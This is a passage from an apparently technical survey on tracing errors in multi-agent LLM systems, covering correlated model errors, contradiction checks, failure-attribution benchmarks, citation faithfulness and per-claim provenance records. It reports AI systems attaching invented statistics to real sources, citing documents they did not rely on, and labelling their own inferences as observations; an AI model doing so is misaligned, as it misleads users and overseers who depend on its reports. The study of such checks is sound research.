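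Repeated attempts at the same game hold difficulty fixed, so comparing them shows whether errors also depend on one another. The correlation between a correct step and an error-free run up to that point was 0.04 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama, and Llama's could be zero. When a step had to bring the goal closer to count as correct, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.27. Errors therefore cluster within runs, but how strongly depends on what counts as an error. Across all games, multiplying Qwen's step accuracies gives a 14% chance of 50 steps without an error, while the observed rate was 27%.

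A monitor that waits longer has more evidence, but it leaves the agent less time to act on a warning. Qwen averaged 16 steps on the easiest type of ALFWorld task and 46 on the hardest. A warning at step 40 leaves ten steps, too few to start over and finish even a typical easy task. An irreversible action, such as booking a flight, can make recovery impossible much earlier.

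## How can contradictions be noticed and traced to the step that caused them?

When two statements contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. This makes a contradiction more useful for finding an error than a forecast that a run will probably fail, which doesn't indicate what went wrong. If one extractor in the accounts example reports a cost of $71.2 billion and another reports $63.1 billion, the contradiction reveals an error but not which figure is wrong or which step caused it.

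### Where contradictions appear

| What conflicts | Example | Simplest check |
|---|---|---|
| Two parts of one output | Costs "rose 8.3%", from $65.7 billion to $63.1 billion | Recalculate the percentage |
| The outputs of two components | One extractor reads $71.2 billion, another $63.1 billion | Compare the fields |
| An output and its source | The report gives $71.2 billion, the filing $63.1 billion | Look up the figure |
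| An output and the system's earlier state | The analyst cites a filing that the retriever logged as missing | Compare with the log |

Numbers are the easiest to check, because a program can recalculate them and test relations that must hold between them. Revenue minus the cost of goods sold equals gross profit. If the filing gives revenue of $66.6 billion and gross profit of $3.5 billion, the cost must be $63.1 billion, so the program can reject $71.2 billion without already knowing the correct value. A check has to use evidence that the error hasn't affected. Recalculating the growth rate would not expose this error, because $71.2 billion is about 8% more than $65.7 billion.

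Consistency within a single text can be a misleading sign of accuracy. In Singh and Pawar's pipeline, reports with one check at the end scored 4.44 out of 5 for internal consistency. Reports with gates at every handoff scored 3.93, although far fewer of them contained a false figure. Singh and Pawar attribute the lower score to gaps left where agents removed false numbers.

To find contradictions between written statements, a system can use an entailment classifier, a model that takes two texts and classifies whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Semantic entropy uses the same kind of classification to group one model's repeated answers. To check a report against its sources, the system splits the report into single claims, finds the most relevant passages for each, and runs the classifier on each pair of passage and claim.

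This method has difficulty with claims that require a calculation. "Costs fell by 4%" may follow from two figures in a table, but a classifier that doesn't do the arithmetic may return "neither". The classifier also has to account for dates, since "costs rose in 2021" is compatible with "costs fell in 2022". Checking a report of 40 claims against itself takes 780 comparisons, one for each pair. A checker can also mistake a warning about an error for an error, as the judge did when it counted other agents' corrections of a wrong travel destination as false statements.

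Contradictions between steps are easy to miss because each statement can be plausible by itself. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) gives an example from a household game in which an agent declares a book ready to be placed, although an earlier step recorded that the book wasn't there. Only comparing the two steps reveals the mistake. If the system keeps a simple table of what it has found and done, a program can check for such conflicts before each action.

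The usual way to check code is to run tests. A failed test means that the code's behavior doesn't match what the test specifies, and either may be at fault. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises ruling out the evaluator and the execution environment before blaming an agent, because the check itself may have crashed, timed out or given an unstable result. Tests can also pass when the code is wrong. If one model wrote both, it may have based them on the same misreading of the request.

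### Checking reasoning line by line

A solution can go wrong on one line and stay consistent with that error afterward. Step-by-step verifiers therefore judge each line given the lines before it. ProcessBench, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in December 2024, tests these verifiers on 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems. Human experts marked the first wrong line in each solution or confirmed that every line was correct.

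The score is the harmonic mean of a verifier's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a verifier that approves everything scores 0. In the original results, GPT-4o scored 61.9 and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 87.9. Both models are now old. Mathematics also suits this kind of check unusually well, because a line either follows from the previous ones or doesn't. Models do much worse at finding the first serious mistake in an agent's run, where a step such as choosing a search query may be neither right nor wrong.

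### Why agreement can be weak evidence

A second checker helps less if it tends to miss the same errors as the first. The formula for two correlated stages applies here, with misses in place of correct results. If two checkers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss 4% of errors. If their misses have a correlation ρ of 0.5, both will miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%. The second checker then catches only 40% of the errors the first one missed, instead of 80%.

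In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Helm (71 models) and Hugging Face (349 models). When two models both answered a Helm question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they had different developers and architectures.

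These percentages are different from ρ, which depends on how often two models are wrong at the same time. Both quantities matter to a system that compares two extractors. Suppose each extractor is wrong 20% of the time with a correlation of 0.5, and they give the same wrong figure in 60% of the cases where both are wrong. When they agree, they are wrong about 9% of the time, so agreement is still informative. But the error rate would be only 2% if their errors were independent and they gave the same wrong figure in a third of the cases where both were wrong.

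Leaderboard figures may overstate the problem, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and some answer keys are wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes one question on which all 37 models chose the same answer that was marked wrong, and six more on which 36 did. Some of this agreement came from flaws in the test.

Shared mistakes also affect models that judge other models. Kim, Garg and colleagues treated one model's answers as the answer key for the rest. This underrated models more accurate than the judge and overrated less accurate ones, because the judge marked the mistakes it shared with the latter as correct. A reviewer from the same model family as the writer is therefore a poor choice for finding the writer's mistakes.

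Voting has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Shared errors probably explain only part of the gap, because a simple vote also gives weak models the same weight as strong ones. At least one model had the right answer for 98.4% of the questions, so the difficulty was recognising which answer was right.

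### Groups that settle on the wrong answer

Agents can also reach false agreement by talking to each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two properties to buy, and then voted. The facts that all four had supported the wrong option, but individual agents had further facts that should have led the group to the right one.

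Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes. Groups running on the other models were right in only 17–36%, which is worse than tossing a coin. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the loss came from the exchange of information. Anthropic compares this with human groups, where people often don't mention facts that only they know, or don't press them once a consensus has formed. The vote doesn't show which of these happened among the agents, but the result fits the earlier case in which agents criticised each other's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared.

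Another of Anthropic's experiments tested whether an agent can use contradictions to identify an unreliable source. The agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that a scout might lie. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually conflict with what the honest scouts said. At higher lying rates, Mythos 5's accuracy in choosing routes stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

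Without the overlap, no contradiction could have appeared, so a system that relies on this method needs more than one component to report on the same facts. Telling agents to be more sceptical is not a general solution. Anthropic points out that this would protect them from the lying scout but make it harder for an agent with a decisive fact to persuade the others.

### When debate or a second model helps

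A second model is most useful when it has evidence the first one lacked, such as the filing. It also helps when a correct answer is easy to recognise once proposed. In the Colombian test, a system that could look up the relevant statute might have picked out many of the correct answers that the majority rejected.

Models from different families can also complement each other. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had models rank the steps most to blame in failed runs, and compared their rankings with those of human experts. Combining one answer from each of three models always matched the experts better than combining three answers from a single model. On the longer runs, the best combination scored 0.50 and the best single model 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. The gain is modest, and Kim, Garg and colleagues' results suggest that two strong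 models from different companies may still share many mistakes. A team can measure this overlap by giving both models the same known errors and counting how many both miss.

Debate works best when the agents have the same facts and disagree about how to reason from them. Singh and Pawar note that the earlier work in which debate improved reasoning used this setup. Even with shared facts, the gains Nilayam and colleagues found depended on the model and the questions. When the facts are split among the agents, it is probably better for each agent to record its evidence and answer before reading the others', so that a later consensus can't erase them.

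### What counts as the decisive step

To decide where to intervene after a run fails, researchers usually look for the decisive step, the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it with a thought experiment in which everything before a given step is kept, that step's action is replaced with a feasible better one, and the system continues from there. If the run would then succeed, the step was a decisive error, and the earliest such step is the root cause.

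In the accounts example, the decisive step is the extractor's choice of row. Having the analyst look up the correct figure would also correct the report, but that step comes later. A spelling mistake by the writer is not decisive, because fixing it would leave the false explanation in place.

There are three ways to look for the decisive step: reading the log, replaying the run with a step changed, and following dependencies backwards.

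An LLM judge can read the log of a run, either all at once or one step at a time, and name the step it considers responsible. The judge needs no access to the original system, but logs can be very long. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), logs of agents answering GAIA questions averaged about 287,000 tokens, and the longest had 7.5 million. *SAFARI* therefore gives the judge tools to search a log and read parts of it.

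*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) replays a run, has the agent redo one step, and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. This tests whether the step affected the outcome, whereas a reader can only judge whether it looks wrong. But an agent may succeed or fail by luck, so each step needs many repetitions. For example, if a bad step cuts the chance of success from 60% to 30%, that drop is hard to distinguish from chance with only ten continuations from just before the step and ten from just after it, because the estimate has a standard error of 21 percentage points. Even with ten continuations per point, testing every point in a 20-step run would take about 210. The system also has to restore its earlier state, which is impossible after a real payment unless the replay runs in a simulated copy.

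The false sentence about supply chains depends on the growth rate, which depends on the extracted cost, which depends on a row in the filing. Someone can trace these links back to a stage that had correct inputs and a wrong output. Records of origin can supply the links, but without them, a method has to infer the links. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) infers them from a language model's attention patterns, which indicate how strongly the model draws on each earlier part of a text. Later steps can show stronger signs of error than the step that caused their errors, so scoring every step separately tends to blame a consequence instead of the cause. The paper's method moves some of that blame back along the inferred links.

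### How accurately can models find it?

The best-known benchmark, Who&When (2025), contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems in which experts marked the decisive step. In the original tests, the best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step. Naming the agent is easier because one agent usually takes several steps. A prediction can therefore be wrong about the step and still name the right agent, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes.

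Later methods have raised step accuracy. *AgenTracer* uses replays and planted faults to label failed runs, then trains a small model on those labels. CHIEF turns the log into a graph of causes and works backwards. ReCast feeds the log to a fixed language model, Qwen3.5-27B, and averages its hidden states over each step. It then trains a small network on 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs to rank the steps. Jin and colleagues compared these methods on Who&When.

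| Method | Automatically designed systems | Hand-built systems |
|---|---|---|
| Random step | 16.4% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, whole log at once | 27.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | 32.0% | 19.0% |
| *AgenTracer* | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| CHIEF | 39.8% | 24.1% |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% |

Even the best method picks the wrong step more often than the right one. The results for hand-built systems are based on only 58 runs, so 33.3% means about 19 correct answers. A shortlist may be enough for a developer. On one set of runs from another benchmark, ReCast's top five candidates included the marked step 78% of the time, while five random guesses might have included it about 60% of the time, since a single random guess was right about one time in eight.

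In TRAIL, Deshpande and colleagues have the judge list every error in a log, with its type and location, instead of naming one step. The 148 logs contain 841 errors, an average of 5.7 each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, had a location accuracy of 55% on GAIA tasks and 24% on software tasks. When both the type and the location had to be right, its accuracy was 18% and 5%. The models tested are from 2025. About 42% of the errors concerned formatting or failure to follow instructions, and many of these probably had no effect on the outcome.

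*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang et al., 2026) collected 693 runs that ended in plausible answers, 443 of them wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro again did best, naming the responsible step in 41.1% of the failed runs, compared with 8.7% for guessing. Tool-use errors were the hardest to locate, with an average accuracy of 11.6% across the five commercial models. Longer runs were also harder, with GPT-5 right 40.3% of the time on runs of up to five steps and 23.9% on runs of eleven or more.

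The AgentHallu scores probably understate how well the models would do on ordinary runs. To make the benchmark difficult, Liu, Yang and colleagues removed every run on which four LLM judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed.

### High scores on planted errors

Labeling real failures takes experts time, so some benchmarks create failures with a known cause. *Who&When Pro* replays the beginning of a successful run exactly and then injects an error. This produced 12,326 failed runs with a known faulty step. Jin and colleagues report that ReCast reached 91.4% accuracy on text runs from this benchmark, twice its best result on Who&When.

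The higher scores are partly due to how the errors were injected. Xu and Gao trained a simple word-based classifier on runs of ALFAgent, one of the systems in Who&When Pro. The classifier scored each step separately, so it could not detect contradictions between steps. It still identified the faulty step from its wording alone in all 311 runs, while GPT-4.1 identified it in 58.8%.

A second clue in ALFAgent runs is that the agent's steps no longer include written reasoning after the injected error, so choosing the last step with reasoning is right 99.7% of the time. Language models that Xu and Gao trained on the benchmark's labels scored at least 99.7%. When the researchers added ordinary task-related reasoning after the error, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. The scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, fell by 4 and 9 points respectively.

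The AFTraj benchmark includes both planted and natural failures. A classifier that saw only the words of the current turn found 65.7% of the planted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Both scored 50.3% overall, because about two thirds of the failures were planted. The type of task may explain some of the difference between planted and natural results, because all the coding failures in the test were planted. Even so, a team choosing a tracing method should give more weight to results on natural failures, where the best scores are far lower.

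### When no single step is to blame

The benchmarks are built on the assumption that every failed run has one decisive step, but experts often disagree about which one it is. In the study by In and colleagues, three experts independently marked every step they thought contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2% and only one marked 56.1%. Some disagreements came from different ideas of how to do the task. For example, an expert who expects an agent to search the web first will fault it for starting with code, while another expert considers that reasonable.

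Replays suggest that judges also confuse mistakes with causes of failure. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted coding agents from intermediate points in 107 failed attempts to fix software bugs and estimated the chance of success from each point. The chance of success did not drop at 66% of the steps that four leading models, acting as judges, had marked as mistaken, and only 7 of 188 answers named the decisive step. Judges from different model families agreed on the exact step in 21 of 57 cases.

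The two newest judges also reported mistakes in 18 of 20 successful runs, so finding a mistake in a failed run is weak evidence that the mistake caused the failure. The judges weren't necessarily wrong about the successful runs, because an agent can make a real mistake and then repair it.

Errors can also combine. *VERSE* (2026) describes an experiment that planted 3,868 single faults in runs that had succeeded. About 36% of these faults made the run fail. In a separate comparison of three pairs of faults, planting both faults in a pair made 81.0% of runs fail, more than either fault did alone.

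Some combinations of errors have no decisive step. Suppose the extractor misreads both this year's cost and last year's, and either error alone would make the growth rate wrong. Correcting only one of them doesn't fix the report, so neither is decisive. *Causal Agent Replay* uses Shapley values to handle interactions between faults. This method from game theory averages each fault's effect over every order in which the faults could be added. In this example, each misreading gets half of the blame.

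The split doesn't show which errors to correct, though. If the report failed only when both errors occurred together, each would also get half the blame, but correcting either one would be enough. A team still has to test the corrections separately and together.

The cause may also lie outside the agents. *POIROT* (2026) allows blame to be assigned to any combination of seven components in a medical system, including hardware and people, which gives 128 possibilities. In one of its scenarios, a parent pressures the team to exceed the permitted number of treatment sessions. Under a benchmark that accepts only an agent's step as the answer, the blame would have to go to whichever agent gave in.

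Reading a log is therefore most useful for producing hypotheses to test. *VERSE* found that log reading identifies the kind of failure far more reliably than where it occurred, and gives its debugging model tools to test its own diagnoses. In the accounts example, a test would replace $71.2 billion with $63.1 billion and rerun the analyst and the writer. If the new reports are consistently correct, the extractor's figure caused the failure. If they still describe a rise in costs, there is another error to find.

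## How can evidence be kept apart from interpretation?

A failure is easier to trace if the system has recorded the basis for each statement. In the accounts example, suppose the writer receives three sentences: costs were $71.2 billion, costs rose by about 8%, and supply problems drove the rise. The extractor took the first from a filing, the analyst calculated the second, and a model inferred the third without a source. All three arrive as plain statements, so the writer has no reason to treat the explanation more cautiously than the figure.

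### A record for each claim

A system can instead pass on a record for each claim.

| No. | Claim | Kind | Source or inputs | Method | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | This year's cost was $71.2 billion | Observed | This year's filing, quoted row | Model chose the row | 0.36 |
| 2 | Last year's cost was $65.7 billion | Observed | Last year's filing, quoted row | Model chose the row | 0.95 |
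| 3 | Both filings define costs the same way | Assumed | None | None | Not estimated |
| 4 | Costs rose 8.4% | Computed | Claims 1, 2 and 3 | Division | 0.34 |
| 5 | Supply problems drove the rise | Inferred | Claim 4, no passage | Model's explanation | Not estimated |

The extractor creates claims 1 and 2. The analyst adds claims 3 and 4, and refers to the earlier claims by number instead of copying their figures. The analyst's 0.34 is 0.36 × 0.95, which is correct only if errors in the two readings are independent and claim 3 holds. The writer can then see that no passage supports claim 5 and that it explains a rise that probably didn't happen.

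Each kind of claim also needs a different check. A reviewer can look up the row for claim 1, repeat the division for claim 4, and search the filing for a stated cause to test claim 5. If the reviewer corrects claim 1 to $63.1 billion, a program can recompute claim 4 as a fall of 4.0% and flag claim 5, because there is no longer a rise to explain.

"Observed" means only that a component read the claim in a source. Claim 1 is an observation, and it is wrong.

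### A precedent from intelligence analysis

US intelligence analysts work under a similar rule. The US National Intelligence University (NIU) traces the rule to the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which used terms for confidence without explaining them. In 2004, Congress required evaluations of whether intelligence reports properly express uncertainty, and Intelligence Community Directive 203 put that requirement into practice in 2007.

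The directive's later version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), tells analysts to distinguish underlying information from assumptions and judgments. It defines assumptions as suppositions that frame or support an argument, and judgments as conclusions based on information, analysis and assumptions. Analysts should state an assumption openly if the argument depends on it, and explain what would follow if it were false. Claim 3 is an assumption of this type, because a change in accounting definitions could produce a rise or fall without any change in the business.

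The directive also separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the judgment. Analysts express likelihood with fixed terms, such as "likely" for 55–80%. Their confidence depends on the basis for the judgment, including the amount and quality of the source material. A report must not combine a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence.

In the extractor's near-tie between three rows, the chance that costs fell was 64%, so an analyst could write that costs likely fell. The analyst would then add that confidence is low, because the estimate depends on a model's unchecked choice between rows. The table above has only one number for each claim, so it would need another field to record confidence separately from likelihood.

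### Quotations that a program can check

Observed claims are the easiest to check. The extractor has to copy the passage that contains the value it reports, and an ordinary program searches the source for that text. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) did this for 5.4 million quotations about plants and animals and found 90.12% of them word for word in the sources. Some of the misses had technical causes, such as quotation marks that the database stored in a different form.

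Quotations from tables are harder to find in the source than quotations from running text. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) failed to find 6–8% of its quotations even with approximate matching, depending on how close the match had to be. Excluding quotations from tables and figures reduced the share to about 1%. Financial filings consist largely of tables, so a team would need to convert them to text reliably before treating a quotation it cannot find as invented.

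A match proves that the passage exists, but not that it supports the claim. If the extractor copied "$71.2 billion" from the wrong row, the check would still pass. *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (2026) therefore also compares the numbers and units in each value with those in its quotation, and for one field checks the position of the quoted headings. An accounts system could require the quotation to include the row label and the year.

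In the satellite study, the system treated values that failed a check as missing. Later checks can detect a missing value but might accept a plausible error. However, the system also lost some correct values this way, and asking the model for quotations caused some new errors.

Free text is harder to check this way. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which extracts legal reasoning from court judgments, could match references by number and year, but checking its free-text fields would have required a second LLM, which might also hallucinate. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) avoids paraphrase by answering questions with passages taken directly from research papers. Such a system can still choose a misleading passage, and it can't report a growth rate that no paper states.

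### Splitting text into single claims

Computed and inferred claims usually have no exact quotation to match, so a checker has to judge whether the sources support them. FActScore, a well-known early method from 2023, splits a long answer into single facts and measures the share that a reliable source supports. ChatGPT scored 58% on biographies, according to *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026).

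Splitting a sentence into separate claims can remove an important part of its meaning. For example, a careless split of "Costs rose 8% because of supply problems" gives "costs rose 8%" and "there were supply problems". The company's filing could support both, and the false claim that supply problems caused the rise would go unchecked. The first part also no longer identifies the company or year.

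Later methods try to keep this context. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) requires each claim to be understandable on its own and to mean the same as it does in the original text. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) lets the model mark a sentence as one that can't be taken out of context, and checks whether the claims preserve the relationships between the sentence's parts. *TriQua* (2026) adds details such as cause or sequence to a simple fact when the fact would be unclear without them. Some sentences, such as hypothetical examples, aren't factual claims, so *DecMetrics* (2025) also assesses whether each claim can be verified.

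Whether a claim counts as supported depends on how strict the checker is. *VeriTrail* (2025) accepts a claim only if a careful reader would infer all of it without adding assumptions or outside knowledge. For instance, a record of someone working on several team projects doesn't support the claim that this person stresses collaboration as a source of innovation. By the same standard, a filing that mentions a port closure doesn't support the claim that supply problems raised costs.

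Comparing words is not enough to separate evidence that contradicts a claim from evidence that doesn't address it. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, tested a word-based score on this task. Its AUROC was 0.008, so it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round, probably because a contradicting passage shares most of its words with the claim. An entailment classifier is meant to tell these cases apart.

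### How often do citations support the claims?

Citations are meant to connect claims to evidence, but two measures of how well they do this can differ widely. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claims. Citation recall is the share of claims needing support that get it from their citations.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured recall in three open-source "deep research" systems, where several agents search the web and write a long report. Recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, often attached an invented statistic to a real source that didn't contain it. Yet its reports scored about as well as MS-Agent's for overall quality, so a general quality score may not reveal the problem.

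On a larger set of questions, AI-Q had a precision of 87.6% and a recall of 64.5%, so most of its citations were good, but about a third of the claims that needed support didn't have enough. These figures are approximate because the LLM that classified the errors agreed with human labels on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences.

Test results for commercial systems also vary widely. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found that 40–68% of the citations from three AI search engines were accurate. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes earlier results of 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. It also found that 3–13% of cited web addresses were fabricated, and argues that tests overestimate reliability when they assume the addresses exist.

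A system that gives more citations doesn't necessarily give more accurate ones. In *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research averaged 111 supported citations per report, far more than the other systems, but its citations were less accurate than Perplexity's.

### Giving later stages the source itself

Hirsch and colleagues also traced where the errors began. AI-Q has a researcher that writes notes from several web pages and an orchestrator that turns them into the report. In the researcher's notes, 70.8% of the sampled sentences contained a mistake. Most of these mistakes were content that the researcher's inputs didn't fully support. Only 3.8% of short extracts from single pages were misleading without their context.

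The researchers therefore replaced the notes with extracts from the pages the notes cited. Precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% and recall from 64.5% to 69.7%, while report quality barely changed. But telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised recall about as much, to 69.6%. With 50 questions and a standard error of about 4 points on each recall figure, either recall gain could be due to chance.

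The source also has to reach the model. Ozturk and Aydiner examined 221 cases in which their system had the text containing the answer. In 118 of them, an old procedure for assembling the model's input dropped that text. After a repair, the text reached the model in all 221 cases. A log that only records which documents the system retrieved would not reveal such a loss.

### Did the model rely on the source it cites?

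A citation can support a claim that the model got from somewhere else. Suppose the extractor's model produces a cost figure of $63.1 billion from its training data, then cites a page that happens to contain it. The citation is correct, but if the company later restates its costs, the model may repeat the old figure and cite the new filing.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalisation. It defines a citation as faithful only if the model relied on the document. In its experiment, up to 57% of citations were not faithful. The result is from 2024, so it doesn't establish the rate for current models.

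The most direct test is to change the source and run the system again. If the filing now gives $58.4 billion and the extractor still reports $63.1 billion, it didn't rely on the filing. Ozturk and Aydiner tried this in five cases, and the answer followed the altered source every time. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a model that follows its source only 55% of the time would pass all five tests about 5% of the time.

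*Why Neighborhoods Matter* (2026) instead removes everything except the cited evidence and has a new agent answer the same question. If the answer is still right, the study counts the cited evidence as sufficient. A model that has memorized the answer could also pass this test, so a run with no evidence would be a useful comparison.

Uncited pages can also affect an answer. In the data behind *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), ChatGPT cited 13.3% of the pages its searches returned. Readers can't tell from the citations whether any of the other pages influenced the answer.

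### Where observation ends

Reading already involves interpretation, which can make it seem impossible to separate observation from interpretation. The extractor has to determine which row matches the question, whether the figures are in thousands or millions, and which year a column covers. The company's accountants also made choices before the figure appeared in the filing.

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) separates evidence from interpretation by type of tool. Observers, such as database queries and sensors, return data about the outside world. Computations transform observations by fixed rules. Generators, such as LLMs, produce new statements, which a system should never store as observations. In the paper's example, an agent calls a "risk expert" that is another LLM, and the system stores its answer, "high risk", alongside real observations.

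Taken strictly, this would exclude every figure that an LLM reads in a filing. With a quotation check, the system can avoid this by splitting claim 1 in two. The words and numbers in the quoted row are an observation that a program has verified, while the statement that the row answers the question is still a model's interpretation. Separating the two shows a reviewer which part of the claim is interpretation and needs checking.

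Romanchuk and Bondar also argue that one LLM can't properly justify another's claims, however good the models are. Their argument is about justification and includes no experiments. Agreement between models that make different errors can still be useful evidence.

Some questions can't be adequately answered from the evidence. In *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026), LLMs inferred young people's mental health from social media conversations and often turned an observed event into a stronger psychological claim. Finding more relevant messages didn't necessarily provide enough evidence. The study proposes separating what a system observed, what it inferred and what remains unestablished. In the accounts example, the cause of the change in costs should be treated as unestablished.

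A system should record why evidence is missing, as well as marking it as missing. Ozturk and Aydiner's specification requires a missing measurement to be left empty, with an explanation, instead of being replaced by zero or a default score. *Mint-Agent* (2026), a system for financial research, records failed searches separately from evidence, so that failing to open a source isn't confused with finding no support.

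### Separate stores, and what tests of them found

Mint-Agent keeps its evidence in a ledger and its plans and conclusions in a separate working memory, with factual claims linked to the ledger. *EvoBelief* (2026) does something similar for agents that learn how their environment works. It never rewrites an entry in its evidence ledger, and the predictions of competing hypotheses must be fixed before a test so that they can't be adjusted to fit the result.

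*Hindsight is 20/20* (Latimer, Boschi and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent's memory into facts about the world, the agent's own experiences, summaries and opinions. Each opinion has a confidence score between 0 and 1. Evidence that supports the opinion raises the score by a fixed step, evidence that weakens it lowers the score by one step, and a contradiction lowers the score by two. Like PropUQ-MAS's rule, this formula does not adjust for shared sources, so copies of one report could inflate the score.

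Hindsight stores facts separately from opinions. With a small open-weight model, it answered 83.6% of questions about long conversations correctly, compared with 39.0% when the model received the whole conversation. But Hindsight also searches and dates its memories, and the test mainly measured factual recall, so the result doesn't show that separating facts from opinions caused the gain.

A separate comparison, *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko, 2026), found no such advantage. The researchers asked each system questions about 81 research papers and allowed it roughly 30,000 characters of retrieved text. Simple text search scored 7.25 out of 10. Theoria, the researchers' own system, which stores evidence and theories in separate layers, scored 7.19, and Hindsight scored 6.53. The test was unfavourable to Hindsight, which received whole papers instead of conversations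 and returned only about 19,000 characters. The test also didn't use Theoria's functions for listing and updating theories. Neither study measured whether separate stores make a wrong conclusion easier to find, though that is the main reason to build them.

Cao and Dou tested claim records more directly. Five agents running on small models passed along claims that the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted. In one version, each agent received and returned plain text. In the other, each agent also received the claim's support status, source, evidence and history.

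| Chain | Meaning unchanged after five agents, text only | Meaning unchanged, with records |
|---|---|---|
| Same model throughout | 62.7% | 97.0% |
| Five different models | 31.3% | 95.7% |

The records evidently helped to stop agents from embellishing unsupported claims. But the agents with records returned the claim in a separate field, which makes copying easy, while the others had to write a summary. In the mixed chain, the first three agents' outputs showed no measurable change, so they were probably just copying the claim, and an analyst has to do more than that.

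The models didn't always keep the records intact. In chains with a single model, agents preserved every field in 84–94% of cases, depending on the stage. Each check covered only what an agent had just received, so the share of chains with a complete record at every stage could be anywhere from 52% to 84%. It would be safer to have a program store the records and give the models only reference numbers.

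*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) uses similar records to judge finished runs. Its system, Sauron, gives each claim a type and an exact location in the logs or stored data. A program checks exact values, and a separate model checks interpretations. That model sees only the claim and the cited content, so the first model's reasoning can't influence it. Sauron rejects claims whose source it can't retrieve.

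Sauron detected 97% of planted faults and raised false alarms on 2% of matching fault-free runs. Competing systems did worse even with the full log, so access to the evidence doesn't explain the whole difference.

### Labels that a model writes itself

If models label their own claims, the labels can be wrong too. For example, an analyst model may label its own explanation as something it observed in the filing. To reduce this risk, *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) has the surrounding software save a signed receipt of each tool call and its result. The model can't forge the signature, so a program can check the model's claims against what the tool returned.

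Basu tested this on 1,800 responses, two thirds of them with planted errors. The method detected 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened and 82.3% of inferences presented as direct tool output. Detecting the second kind of error depends partly on the model's own labels, and the models followed the labelling instructions only about 85–92% of the time. Real errors may also be subtler than planted ones, and checking receipts can't detect when the tool itself returned wrong data.

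Claims with no tool evidence were still correct 71.2% of the time, so deleting them all would remove more correct statements than wrong ones.

Software can assign some labels without relying on the model. It can mark a database result as observed and a calculator's output as computed, and treat everything an LLM writes as inferred unless it passes a check against the source. The analyst's explanation about supply problems would then reach the writer as an inference, even if the analyst was certain of it.

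## How do memory and records of origin help to find and undo errors?

Many agents save results in a memory that later runs can search. This saves work, but it also lets errors carry over into later runs. Suppose the accounts system saves an incorrect figure, "cost of goods sold: $71.2 billion". A year later, the true cost is $64.0 billion, and the analyst takes the previous year's figure from memory. It reports a fall of 10%, although costs rose by 1.4%. The first run didn't save the extractor's confidence of 0.36 or the two rival rows, so the entry gives no sign that the figure was uncertain. Xia and colleagues describe this as one way early errors compound, because later decisions build on a saved result that was based on weak evidence.

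### How false entries get into memory

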